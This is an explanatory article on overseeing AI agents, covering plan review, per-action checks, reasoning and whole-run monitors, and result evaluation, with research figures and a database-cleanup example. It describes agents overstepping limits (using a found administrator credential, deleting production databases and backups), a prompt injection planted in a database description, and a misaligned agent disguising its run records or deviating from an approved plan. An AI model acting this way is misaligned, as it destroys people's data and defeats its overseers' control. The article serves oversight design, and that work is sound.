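# Reviewing an AI agent's plan in advance, monitoring it as it works, and evaluating the result

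## Where an agent's work can be checked

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing actions, seeing their results and choosing again. While a chatbot only replies with text, an agent can also run commands, edit files, call web services and delete things, so its mistakes can affect real systems. Well-known examples are the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI.

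People who deploy agents have an obvious reason to check the agents' work, and in some settings they also have a legal one. Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats human oversight as a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, observe that the models of oversight behind such rules were developed for systems with identifiable points at which a person could step in. An agent instead takes many small actions in sequence. Stopping to check each one defeats the purpose of delegating, but checking only the overall pattern can come too late. Whoever sets up the oversight therefore has to decide at which points to check, which is easier if they know how the agent produces its actions.

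### The agent cycle

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of how their coding agents run, Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The core is the same in both:

1. The user states a task. A program around the model, often called the harness, adds standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends everything to the model.
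2. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command to run. One tool call is one action.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The model receives the longer conversation and responds again. This repeats until a response contains no tool call.

A run is the whole sequence from task to final answer. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. Larger tasks can take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin mentions hundreds.

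The model can act on a file or database only by writing a request, which the harness either carries out or declines. Checks on individual actions take place between the request and its execution. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a developer can attach code, called a hook, that runs before a tool runs, after it returns, or when the agent finishes. If a hook blocks a call before the tool runs, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. The run then continues, and the agent typically tries another approach.

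A plan is an optional part of the cycle. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores and proposes changes without editing source files. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan as it works, so the plan late in a run may differ from the one the user read at the start.

A reasoning model works through a problem in text, called the chain of thought, before it acts or answers. This text can appear in every round, just before the tool call. How much of it a checker can see depends on the vendor. In the exchange that Bolin prints, the user's machine receives the reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block. In Anthropic's toolkit, a setting controls whether the developer receives the text.

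The final result has two parts that people easily confuse: the agent's closing message and the state of the files, databases or accounts it worked on. Bolin notes that a software agent's primary output is often the code on the machine, not the message about it. The agent may well have already tested its own work, since Anthropic describes verifying results as one phase of the cycle, but that test is not independent.

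### A run with five places to check it

Suppose a user at a company tells an agent, "Remove the unused test databases from our cloud account." The agent lists the databases and finds nine with "test" in the name. It looks up when each one last had a connection, finds that six have had none for 30 days, and proposes deleting those six. The user agrees. The agent issues six deletion commands, one after another, and reports that it has removed six unused test databases.

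One of the six, orders-test, belongs to the finance team, which opens it once a quarter.

Someone could catch this at five points, and the checker's position differs at each of them.

| Check | Evidence available | Harm still preventable | What the checker must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review, before any deletion | The request, the six names, whatever the agent looked up | All of it | Are these the right databases, and does 30 days without a connection mean "unused"? |
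| Action check, just before each deletion | The exact command and its target, plus the request and earlier steps if the checker receives them | This deletion and later ones | Did the user authorise deleting this particular database? |
| Reasoning monitor, a person or model reading the chain of thought | The reasoning text or a summary of it | This deletion, if the monitor reads before the tool runs; otherwise only later ones | Did the agent pass over a doubt, or pursue an aim the user never set? |
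| Whole-run monitor, judging the actions together | All actions and results so far, in order | Whatever has not yet happened | Do the steps add up to something nobody approved? |
| Result evaluation, after the work | The closing message, the account as it now stands, the logs, complaints | Further damage; the loss itself only if a good backup survives | Is the job done, and is anything missing that should be there? |

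Checks lower in the table have more evidence to draw on but less chance of preventing harm. The plan reviewer can still stop the whole plan, but has only a list of names and one criterion to judge it by. When the finance team's quarterly report fails, it is clear that orders-test was in use, but the database has already been deleted.

According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, the need for checking depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and what the agent's design enables it to do. The paper lists deleting or overwriting data among the irreversible actions. A backup helps only if the same mistake doesn't destroy it too. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his alexeyondata newsletter, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how his agent destroyed a course platform's live database and its automated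 snapshots during a cleanup of duplicate cloud resources. He got the data back about 24 hours later because the cloud provider's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own console.

An agent can also do damage too quickly for a person watching the screen to stop it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS, along with all its backups, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. Preventing such damage requires a check that holds the command before it runs, until it is approved or rejected.

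Some protection requires no judgement during the run. A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and commands the agent can reach. Its main strength is that it works the same way whatever the agent intends, but it has to allow the actions the task requires. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Deleting a cloud database requires network access, so a sandbox around the user's laptop would either stop the whole cleanup or fail to protect orders-test. The useful limit would be in the cloud account, for instance a credential that can delete only databases with a particular label. A sandbox also may not cover every tool. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and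 tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

### Before, during and after

The vocabulary for these moments is a mess. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, distinguish three moments of verification:

- Pre-execution verification examines the plan in full before any of it runs. It can prevent irreversible effects, but it needs a complete plan.
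- Runtime verification examines each action before it executes, or at most a few steps ahead. It copes with plans that the agent makes up as it goes, but it cannot judge actions the agent has not yet generated.
- Post-hoc verification analyses the full record after the task ends. It serves auditing and learning, and comes too late to prevent harm during the run.

Of the 38 studies, 15 check an agent's work before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards, while the other 9 don't have a defined time for the check. Most of the methods used before execution need a finite workflow specified in advance, so their larger number is less encouraging than it seems. An agent that works out its next step from the last tool output has no such workflow.

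*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, classifies the check on a proposed tool call as "pre-execution" and uses "runtime" for tracking information flow and changes of state. Baum and colleagues use "runtime" for the entire engagement, from writing the agent's instructions to inspecting what it returned. A vendor who advertises "runtime protection" could mean any of these.

An action check is both pre-execution and runtime because it happens before the action and during the task. When the check on orders-test takes place, the agent has not deleted that database, but it has been running for some time and may already have deleted others. Asking what the check comes before is usually enough to settle an argument about the terms.

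Plan review happens before the task, and action checks happen during it. Reasoning monitors must run during the task if they are meant to prevent anything, but a person or a model can also read the reasoning later from the logs. A whole-run monitor can work during the run or on the finished record. Result evaluation happens after the task.

In practice, oversight starts earlier than the three moments suggest. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found four forms of oversight: control in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time, and review afterwards. Control in advance means configuring the agent before giving it a task. For the database cleanup, that would include writing a line stating which teams own which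 databases, which might have saved orders-test before there was any plan to review. Because the group was small and specialised, the study can show that these practices exist, but not how common they are.

### Why an agent does harm

An agent can make the same deletion for different reasons. Anthropic lists four reasons in the threat model for Claude Code's automatic approval feature, in which a second model allows or blocks actions in place of the user.

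*Overeager behaviour* occurs when the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve. In the cleanup, one deletion fails with a permission error, so the agent searches the configuration files, finds an administrator's credential and uses it. This behaviour is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and reads like ordinary problem-solving.

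In an *honest mistake*, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. The deletion of orders-test is one example. Grigorev's case is another, at least according to Fortune (2026), which traces it to a setup mistake on a new laptop that left the automation unable to tell the real system from the duplicates. Reading the agent's reasoning more carefully may not help much here, since the reasoning rests on the same misjudgment. The checker needs a fact from outside the run, such as who owns the database.

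In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an agent that reads database descriptions to find out what is unused might find an instruction in one test database's description field for any cleanup tool to delete orders-prod as well, and follow it.

A *misaligned model* pursues a goal of its own. It might put the database that stores records of its past runs on the deletion list and describe it as stale test data, so that nobody can review those records. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it wrote that it did not see this cause in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release. This is a developer's statement about its own models at one date, so applying it to other or later models would require new evidence.

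Real incidents do not always fit a single category. The OECD's summary of the PocketOS case, which is itself AI-generated, attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task, which sounds like an honest mistake. Techzine, relaying the founder's account, reports that the agent ran into a credentials problem in a staging environment (a copy used for trying things out), tried to fix it without being asked, and used an access token with far broader rights than its intended purpose required, which sounds overeager. It was probably some of each. Anthropic points out that the defence is to block the action whatever its cause, which is right for a single action. The cause still matters for choosing where to check, because it determines which evidence would have revealed the problem.

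Actions that are acceptable individually can cause harm together. Dantas and colleagues describe effects that are "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic". Suppose an agent deletes a database's old backups to save storage costs, which is acceptable because the database still exists. Later it deletes the database, which is acceptable because backups exist. A checker who considers only whether each step is recoverable on its own will approve both, and the data will be permanently lost. Any of the four causes can produce such a sequence. Grigorev's agent also reached its destructive command through steps that each seemed reasonable to him at the time.

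### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check can let a harmful action through or stop a harmless one. Suppose it rules on 1,000 proposed deletions, of which 20 are harmful:

| | Check blocks | Check allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of harmful cases that the check lets through, here 3 out of 20, or 15%. The false alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. A stricter check generally misses fewer harmful cases but blocks or flags more harmless ones.

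Neither rate gives the chance that a particular alarm is right. Although this check's false alarm rate sounds low, only 17 of its 66 alarms, about one in four, were justified, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. A person who handles these alarms will spend most of their time on false ones and will likely become less attentive.

The miss rate is also harder to measure than the false alarm rate, because harmful actions are rare. Anthropic estimated false alarms for its approval feature from 10,000 real tool calls, but it had only 52 real overeager actions for estimating misses, so each one moves the result by about two percentage points. Those 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed.

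Finally, an error rate needs a unit, because rates per action and per run aren't directly comparable. If a check has a 5% false alarm rate per action and its errors are independent, a run of 20 harmless actions has a 64% chance of being interrupted at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Converting between the two rates requires knowing how long the runs are and whether the check tends to repeat the same error.

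## Reviewing the plan before work starts

How well plan review works depends on how much detail the plan contains and whether the reviewer knows what the agent failed to look up.

### From request to approved plan

The procedure is much the same whether the reviewer is a person or a program:

1. The agent investigates with read-only access. For the database cleanup it may list the databases, read their descriptions and look up recent connections, but its credential does not allow it to delete anything.
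2. The agent submits a list of steps, along with what it found.
3. The reviewer approves the plan, edits it, or rejects it with a reason. After an edit or a rejection the agent writes a new version, and the reviewer reads that one too.
4. Once the reviewer has approved a version, the agent receives the permissions its steps require and starts work.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that lets users review a plan before its agents carry it out. The agents browse the web, run code and handle files. If the request is unclear, the lead agent asks the user a question. Otherwise it writes a plan in which each step has a title, some details and the name of the sub-agent that will carry it out. The user can edit the text directly, ask for changes in a message, have the plan regenerated, or accept it, and work starts only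 after the user accepts. If the agent gets stuck later, it drafts a new plan and asks for approval again. The main reason for reviewing the plan first is that a run can take minutes or hours, so clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand takes much less time than doing so afterward.

The agent's credentials should enforce read-only access while it investigates, since an agent can ignore an instruction not to change anything. Read-only access still leaves a risk, because the agent reads text that other people wrote, and a prompt injection in a database description can shape the plan before any reviewer sees it. The reviewer should therefore get the raw results of the agent's lookups as well as the agent's summary of them.

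Aviation researchers call this arrangement management by consent, in which the automation proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator objects. Olson and Sarter studied management by consent with airline pilots, whose position resembles a plan reviewer's. Consent protects against a bad proposal only if the operator can work out what the automation will do.

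### What a checkable plan contains

Nobody can check the plan "delete unused databases", because it leaves the agent to decide later what "unused" means and which databases qualify. The agent in the running example did better by naming six databases and giving its criterion. The user still approved deleting orders-test, because the plan lacked the facts that would have raised a doubt.

A checkable step names six things. For orders-test, the entry could look like this:

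| The step names | Entry for orders-test | Mistake this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact resource | The database orders-test, with its unique identifier and its cloud account | A live database with a similar name |
| Effect | Deletes the database and its automated snapshots | A loss wider than the word "delete" suggests |
| Reversibility | Irreversible, except from an exported copy in a separate account | A backup that disappears along with the original |
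| Precondition | The owner, finance, has confirmed that nobody needs it, and a trial restore of the copy has worked | "Unused" inferred from a quiet month |
| Permission needed | A credential that can delete the six listed databases and nothing else | An administrator's credential for a small job |
| Stopping condition | Stop and report if the identifier differs, a new connection appears or a deletion fails | A workaround that nobody authorised |

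The precondition would have saved orders-test. A connection log doesn't show who owns a database, so the agent would have had to ask someone or leave the entry blank. The form should allow "unknown" as an entry, because an agent required to answer may guess, while a blank at least shows the reviewer what nobody has checked. The reversibility line would have helped Alexey Grigorev, whose automated snapshots disappeared with his database.

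Each step should also contain only one action, because a reviewer who agrees with half of a step can easily approve the rest. Five of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI found its plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step.

Few people will read a plan to the end if it has six entries for each of twenty steps, so I would ask for full entries only for steps that change something, and one line for each step that only reads. In the cleanup, six steps would then need full entries. Magentic-UI's developers label every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible to decide when to interrupt the user. Sorting a plan by the same labels could also put the irreversible steps first.

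### How well people judge plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether involving people in planning makes them better judges of a plan. The researchers analysed results from 248 participants recruited online. Each participant used a simulated assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant's initial plans were flawed for three of the tasks and good for the other three.

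The experiment had four groups, which differed in whether participants could edit the plan and whether they checked each action or let the assistant execute the plan. Before execution, every participant answered a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating of 5 or distrusted a plan with a lower rating. They rated edited plans on the same scale.

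In the table, each range covers the two groups that differed only in how execution worked.

| Task | Plan quality as generated | Plan quality after editing | Calibrated trust, no editing | Calibrated trust, with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–20% | 13–27% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21% | 17–20% |
| Repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% | 7–10% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% | 80–90% |
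| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% | 82–90% |
| Japan trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% | 75–85% |

Average calibrated trust was about 50% in all four groups. Someone who trusted all six plans without reading them would have scored exactly 50%, because half of the plans were good. Editing did not improve the average, and its only significant effect on calibrated trust was to lower it in the alarm task.

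The measure is sometimes harsh. The credit card plan fell short of the top rating, yet it led to a correct result in more than 70% of runs when nobody edited it, so trusting it was often reasonable. The currency task gives clearer evidence because its unedited plan never succeeded. The plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step. Between 80% and 89% of the participants who could not edit the plan trusted it anyway. When participants could edit it, the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%, which means that most of them did not repair the plan.

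Editing also made good plans worse. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plan. One participant called the planning stage challenging and added, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

These numbers don't apply directly to a professional reviewing a database cleanup. The participants were crowd workers in a simulation who earned a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, and the model was already old. The flawed plans contained errors but nothing dangerous, and participants had to remember a formatting rule from the tutorial to spot the error in the currency plan. A tidy, well-structured plan probably looks right to professionals too, and He and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the flawed plans because they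 looked plausible.

People judge plans better when everything they need is on the page. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 participants to accept or reject plans for a puzzle in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Half of the plans from the language model, GPT-4o, were wrong. Even though the puzzle had no hidden facts, participants judged an average of only 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly, or 76%, where guessing would give 50%. In another condition, participants could ask the model to rewrite the plan from a chosen step onward. Their accuracy was lower, at 69%, and their trust in the planner was somewhat higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected, and so read it less critically.

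Chen and colleagues also report that explanations raised accuracy to 88%. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because a message told participants in that condition whether the plan was correct before they decided. Surprisingly, they still got 12% of the decisions wrong.

Studies in more natural settings show why people edit plans. Most of Magentic-UI's twelve users who edited a plan did so to add their own preferences, such as how they wanted something done. *Cocoa* (2024), a study of a plan editor for scientific researchers, found that participants accepted most of the proposed steps unchanged; they made 28 edits and only 4 deletions. Deleting so little is fine for a literature search, but in the database cleanup the most important edit is removing a line from the list.

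### Rejecting 39% of plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in everyday use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission prompts, which each ask about a single action.

This suggests that people review plans more closely than permission prompts. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes the work in terms the user cares about, while dozens of permission prompts can wear people down. People who work with plans may also have chosen tasks they care about more, which would raise the rejection rate whether they were reviewing plans or prompts.

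The 39% rejection rate does not measure how many dangerous plans people catch. If users review 1,000 plans, 20 of them dangerous, and reject 390, the rejected plans could include all 20 dangerous ones or none. A user may reject a plan because it threatens a database or because they want a different programming library, and the Magentic-UI sessions suggest that preferences account for many of the changes people make.

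Measuring how often reviewers catch dangerous actions requires planting some and counting how many they catch. Anthropic did this with permission prompts. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one prompt replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% refused it. The experiment included no dangerous plans, so its result cannot be used as a catch rate for plans. An organisation can run its own version by occasionally adding a bad step to a plan, such as a seventh database that is plainly in use, and making sure the altered plan can never run. The test needs a fair number of trials, because even if reviewers catch all 20 planted steps, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

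### Models trained to find risky plans

A model can read every plan, including those that no person has time to read. Huang, Hua and colleagues trained one called Safiron (*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, 2025). It receives the planned sequence of tool calls and returns a verdict (harmless or risky), a category of risk and a short explanation.

Real examples of dangerous plans are scarce, so the researchers manufactured them. A language model wrote a harmless plan for some task, and a second step corrupted it in one of four ways:

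- changing a single action into a harmful one;
- replacing several consecutive actions with a harmful sequence;
- cutting the plan short and steering it to a different, harmful end;
- replacing actions in the middle while keeping the original last action, so that the plan still appears to finish the task.

In the cleanup, a plan of the last kind might end with the expected report of six deleted databases but copy one of them to an outside server along the way.

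Huang and colleagues built a test set, Pre-Exec Bench, of 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans written by eight models. All three human reviewers had to approve each pair of plans. The published results include the share of risky plans each model caught and its accuracy over all plans. The false alarm rates below are calculated from those two figures.

| Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
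| Safiron | 2.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.7% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 31% |

GPT-5 missed the fewest risky plans because it flagged nearly every plan. A vendor could truthfully advertise that such a model catches 99% of risky plans, so a buyer needs to know both what share of risky plans a checker catches and what share of safe plans it wrongly flags. The general-purpose models in this table are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

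Safiron's result is impressive, but it was tested under favourable conditions. The training data and the benchmark use the same four ways of corrupting a plan, and the model that generated the training data is also one of the eight that wrote the test plans. Huang and colleagues kept the benchmark itself out of training, so Safiron couldn't have memorised the answers, but it could still have been familiar with the style. Risky plans also make up 40% of the benchmark. If only 2% of real plans were risky, and Safiron's rates of missed risks and false alarms stayed the same, fewer than one in four of its alarms would be correct. Safiron also named the correct category for only 65% of the risky plans it caught, so its labels would be of limited help to a person handling the alarms.

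A larger limitation is that the model can judge a plan only from the input it receives. The step "Delete orders-test; no connection in 30 days" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the finance team's quarterly report uses that database. A trained model would also lack this information, so its input would need to include a register of database owners.

Later work has moved partly towards judging single steps. *StepGuard* (2026) points out that Safiron's training data labels only whole plans and omits what the agent observes after each action. *StepGuard*'s model therefore assesses proposed tool calls in the context of the run so far, which makes it an action check.

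*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper about robots, describes how a system that rejects a plan can either end the task or return the objection to the agent and ask for a safer plan. Asking again saves useful work, but the agent may still settle on an unsafe plan after repeated attempts. Each resubmission is another chance for an imperfect checker to approve a bad plan, so it makes sense to limit the number of attempts and show a human reviewer the rejected versions.

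### Testing a plan against written rules

A formal verifier takes a different approach. It needs the plan as a sequence of precisely defined actions and a safety rule in a logical language, and it determines whether the sequence satisfies the rule. If someone has written the rule "never delete a database before a trial restore of its copy has succeeded", the logical form for a database *d* is:

¬delete(*d*) **W** restored(*d*)

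The symbol ¬ means "not", and **W** ("weak until") means the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or for the whole plan if it never does. A plan that deletes orders-test at step 4 and tests the backup at step 5 fails the check, and the verifier can identify step 4 as the violation.

Verifiers are good at catching harmful combinations of actions that a reviewer could miss when reading a plan step by step. For example, a verifier could enforce a rule that at least one copy of the data must always remain. It tracks how many copies are left after each action, so it would stop the agent that deletes the backups and then the database.

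The hard part is translating ordinary language into logic. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into a standard planning language kept their meaning. Most such translations are grammatically valid, so the verifier reports no error and certifies the plan against the wrong rule. Model-written rules also leave gaps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a system whose generated rules covered 70.96% of the necessary constraints. These figures come from narrow tests, and Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims they examined in this field.

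It therefore seems wise to have people write a few rules by hand about facts that a program can determine exactly, such as which account a database is in, what label it carries, and whether another copy exists. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works with the project, which a list of forbidden commands can't capture. Whether a database is "unused" likewise depends on how people work with it. A verifier can confirm that the plan includes a step for getting the owner's agreement, but finance still has to decide whether to agree.

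### Where plan review fails

Some facts do not exist yet when the reviewer reads the plan. Wang and colleagues argue that it is impossible to authorise everything in advance, because new sub-goals emerge and outside conditions change while the agent works. In a test of Magentic-UI on 53 browser puzzles, the agent had to replan in 52.9% of tasks. People change their minds too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which also reports on twelve Magentic-UI users and may draw on the same sessions, mentions some who changed the plan after the agent gave its first answer.

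The remedy is to approve less at a time. For the cleanup, the reviewer could first approve a reversible stage in which the agent only blocks connections to the six databases for 100 days. Finance would notice at the end of the quarter, complain, and regain access to orders-test within minutes. The reviewer would approve the deletions only after this stage. Keeping a database during the delay costs a few dollars a month, which is little compared with the possible loss.

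Vague steps cause a different problem, because the reviewer and the agent can interpret them differently even when both act in good faith. If the plan contains "clean up related resources", the reviewer may picture a few leftover log files while the agent deletes the backups. A precise plan makes such misunderstandings less likely but does not rule them out. He and colleagues examined 717 cases in which the plan had the top rating, and 235 of them still ended in a wrong result, mostly because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. In the Japan task, for example, the plan was good but the assistant often selected an itinerary that did not match the request.

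Reading a persuasive plan more carefully offers little protection, because the reviewer is checking the agent's argument against the agent's own evidence. Checking one fact independently helps more. Before approving six database deletions, for example, the reviewer could ask the owner of the database with the most data whether it is still in use, without first reading the agent's reasons for calling it unused. Asking the agent to revise the plan is a poor substitute, given what happened to accuracy when participants in the robot puzzle did that.

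A reviewer may also lack the necessary knowledge. In the running example, the user who requested the cleanup also reviewed the plan, and did not know that finance used the database. Mozannar and colleagues ran a relevant experiment with language models as simulated users. The agent alone completed 30.3% of 162 tasks that required web browsing and file work. It completed 42.6% when the simulated user was a more capable model, and 51.9% when the simulated user was no more capable than the agent but had background information on each task, including a human-written solution plan. The simulated users also helped during the run and sometimes supplied the final answer, so plan feedback accounts for only part of the improvement. Still, having the right information raised the completion rate more than being generally more capable did. An organisation should send each part of a plan to whoever owns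 the affected resource, even if a senior engineer is available to read all of it.

Finally, a misaligned agent could submit an acceptable plan that it does not mean to follow. For example, it could list six databases to delete, get approval, and then delete a seventh. Even an expert reviewer couldn't detect this from the plan alone, because detecting it requires comparing the plan with the agent's actions. The corrupted plans in Pre-Exec Bench don't test for this, because the harmful step is written into them.

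An agent could also hide its aim inside a plan that it follows exactly, for example by describing the records of its own past runs as stale test data. Comparing its actions with the plan would not reveal the deception. The reviewer's chance to catch it is at the planning stage, by opening the database or asking its owner what it contains.

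## Holding the agent to the approved plan

Approving a plan does not restrain the agent, because the plan is only text in the conversation. The harness will carry out whatever tool call the model requests next, whether or not it is in the plan. The agent may depart from the plan, or follow it after the facts behind the approval have changed. To prevent harm in either case, a program outside the model must check each action against the plan and the current facts before the action runs.

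### How often agents depart from their plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) write a plan and then work on the task with the plan in view but not enforced. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every planned step in order, allowing extra actions between steps. The table gives the share of runs that passed, and each range covers the three models.

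| Benchmark | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

The exact percentages are unreliable. On a sample of 100 runs, the program agreed only weakly with two human raters, who agreed just as weakly with each other. Measurement error could also explain some of the decline for longer plans, because a program that sometimes fails to recognise a completed step will fail more runs when there are more steps. For oversight, the more serious limitation is that the test ignores extra steps, so an agent that deleted all six approved databases in order and then a seventh would pass.

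Agents also depart from plans that other people give them. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which four models fixed software bugs, most of them under some version of a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. They scored each run from 0 to 1:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

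Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run combined, so unplanned kinds of work lower it. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the patch, skipping both test phases, scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives 0.63 overall.

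Even when the researchers repeated the plan every five steps, average compliance ranged from 0.42 (DeepSeek-R1, on bugs it failed to fix) to 0.92 (Devstral-small, on bugs it fixed). The reminders are worth having because they helped the agents fix more bugs, but they don't force an agent to follow the plan.

Many departures from the plan came from habits the models had probably learned in training. When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the test on easy bugs. These departures are mostly harmless, so a checker that flagged every difference between plan and run would produce mostly false alarms. A plan that left out a useful phase also led to worse results than no plan, which is a reason to be careful about which plans to make binding.

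### When the facts change after approval

Suppose that at 10:00 the user approves the deletion of another of the six databases, search-test. The approval is correct, since nobody has used the database for months. At 10:40 a developer chooses it for a release test and loads new data into it. At 11:00 the agent, still working through its list, deletes the database.

Security researchers call this gap time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in 66 multi-step agent tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, a later step relied on information that an earlier step had read and that could have changed in between. An attacker can exploit the gap deliberately, but a colleague's badly timed change can cause the same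 problem. Browser agents are exposed too, because a web page can change between plan and action. There is little research on the problem; the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on it.

The remedy is to recheck the preconditions immediately before the action. The approved plan must therefore record the facts the reviewer relied on, such as the time of the last connection, so that a program can compare them with the current ones. A recheck shortens the gap between check and action, but someone could still connect before the deletion. Lilienthal and Hong shortened the gap further by combining the check and the action in one tool call, which cut the average gap in their messaging tests from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. This saves the time the model would have spent reading the result of the check, but it means that the tool's own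 code must contain the condition for going ahead.

For an irreversible step it is better to close the gap with a lock. Deleting search-test would then work like this:

1. The deletion tool confirms that the database's unique identifier matches the approved one.
2. It blocks new connections.
3. It looks for open connections and compares the time of the last connection with the time recorded at approval.
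4. If nothing has changed, it deletes the database. Otherwise it restores access and reports the change.

After the second step, nobody can start using the database unnoticed.

People should choose which preconditions to recheck. Lilienthal and Hong had GPT-4o label risky pairs of tools based on the tools' descriptions. A monitor using those labels detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Rechecking also misses anything the original check was unable to detect. It would not have protected orders-test, whose connection log showed no more activity at 11:00 than at 10:00.

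### Turning approved steps into permissions

Making a plan binding means converting it from advice into a list of permissions that a program enforces:

1. Someone translates each approved step into an entry with a tool, exact arguments, the steps that must come first, and the conditions to recheck. For search-test, the entry could permit one call to the deletion tool, with that database's identifier, after a successful trial restore of its copy.
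2. The reviewer approves the entries themselves, because a loose translation could permit more than the prose plan did.
3. A gate in the harness holds every tool call the agent requests and compares it with the entries that are open at that point.
4. If the call matches and its conditions still hold, the gate lets it run, records the result and opens the next entry.
5. If the call does not match, the gate refuses it and returns a message to the agent stating what failed to match and what is allowed now.
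6. After a fixed number of refusals, the gate stops the run and alerts a person.

The order matters because permitted actions can be harmful in combination, as with the backups and the database. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent that is allowed to select an unreviewed version of some software and to direct customer traffic to the selected version. The second action is safe only if a review takes place in between. A plain list of allowed tools cannot separate the safe run from the harmful one, because the final action is the same in both.

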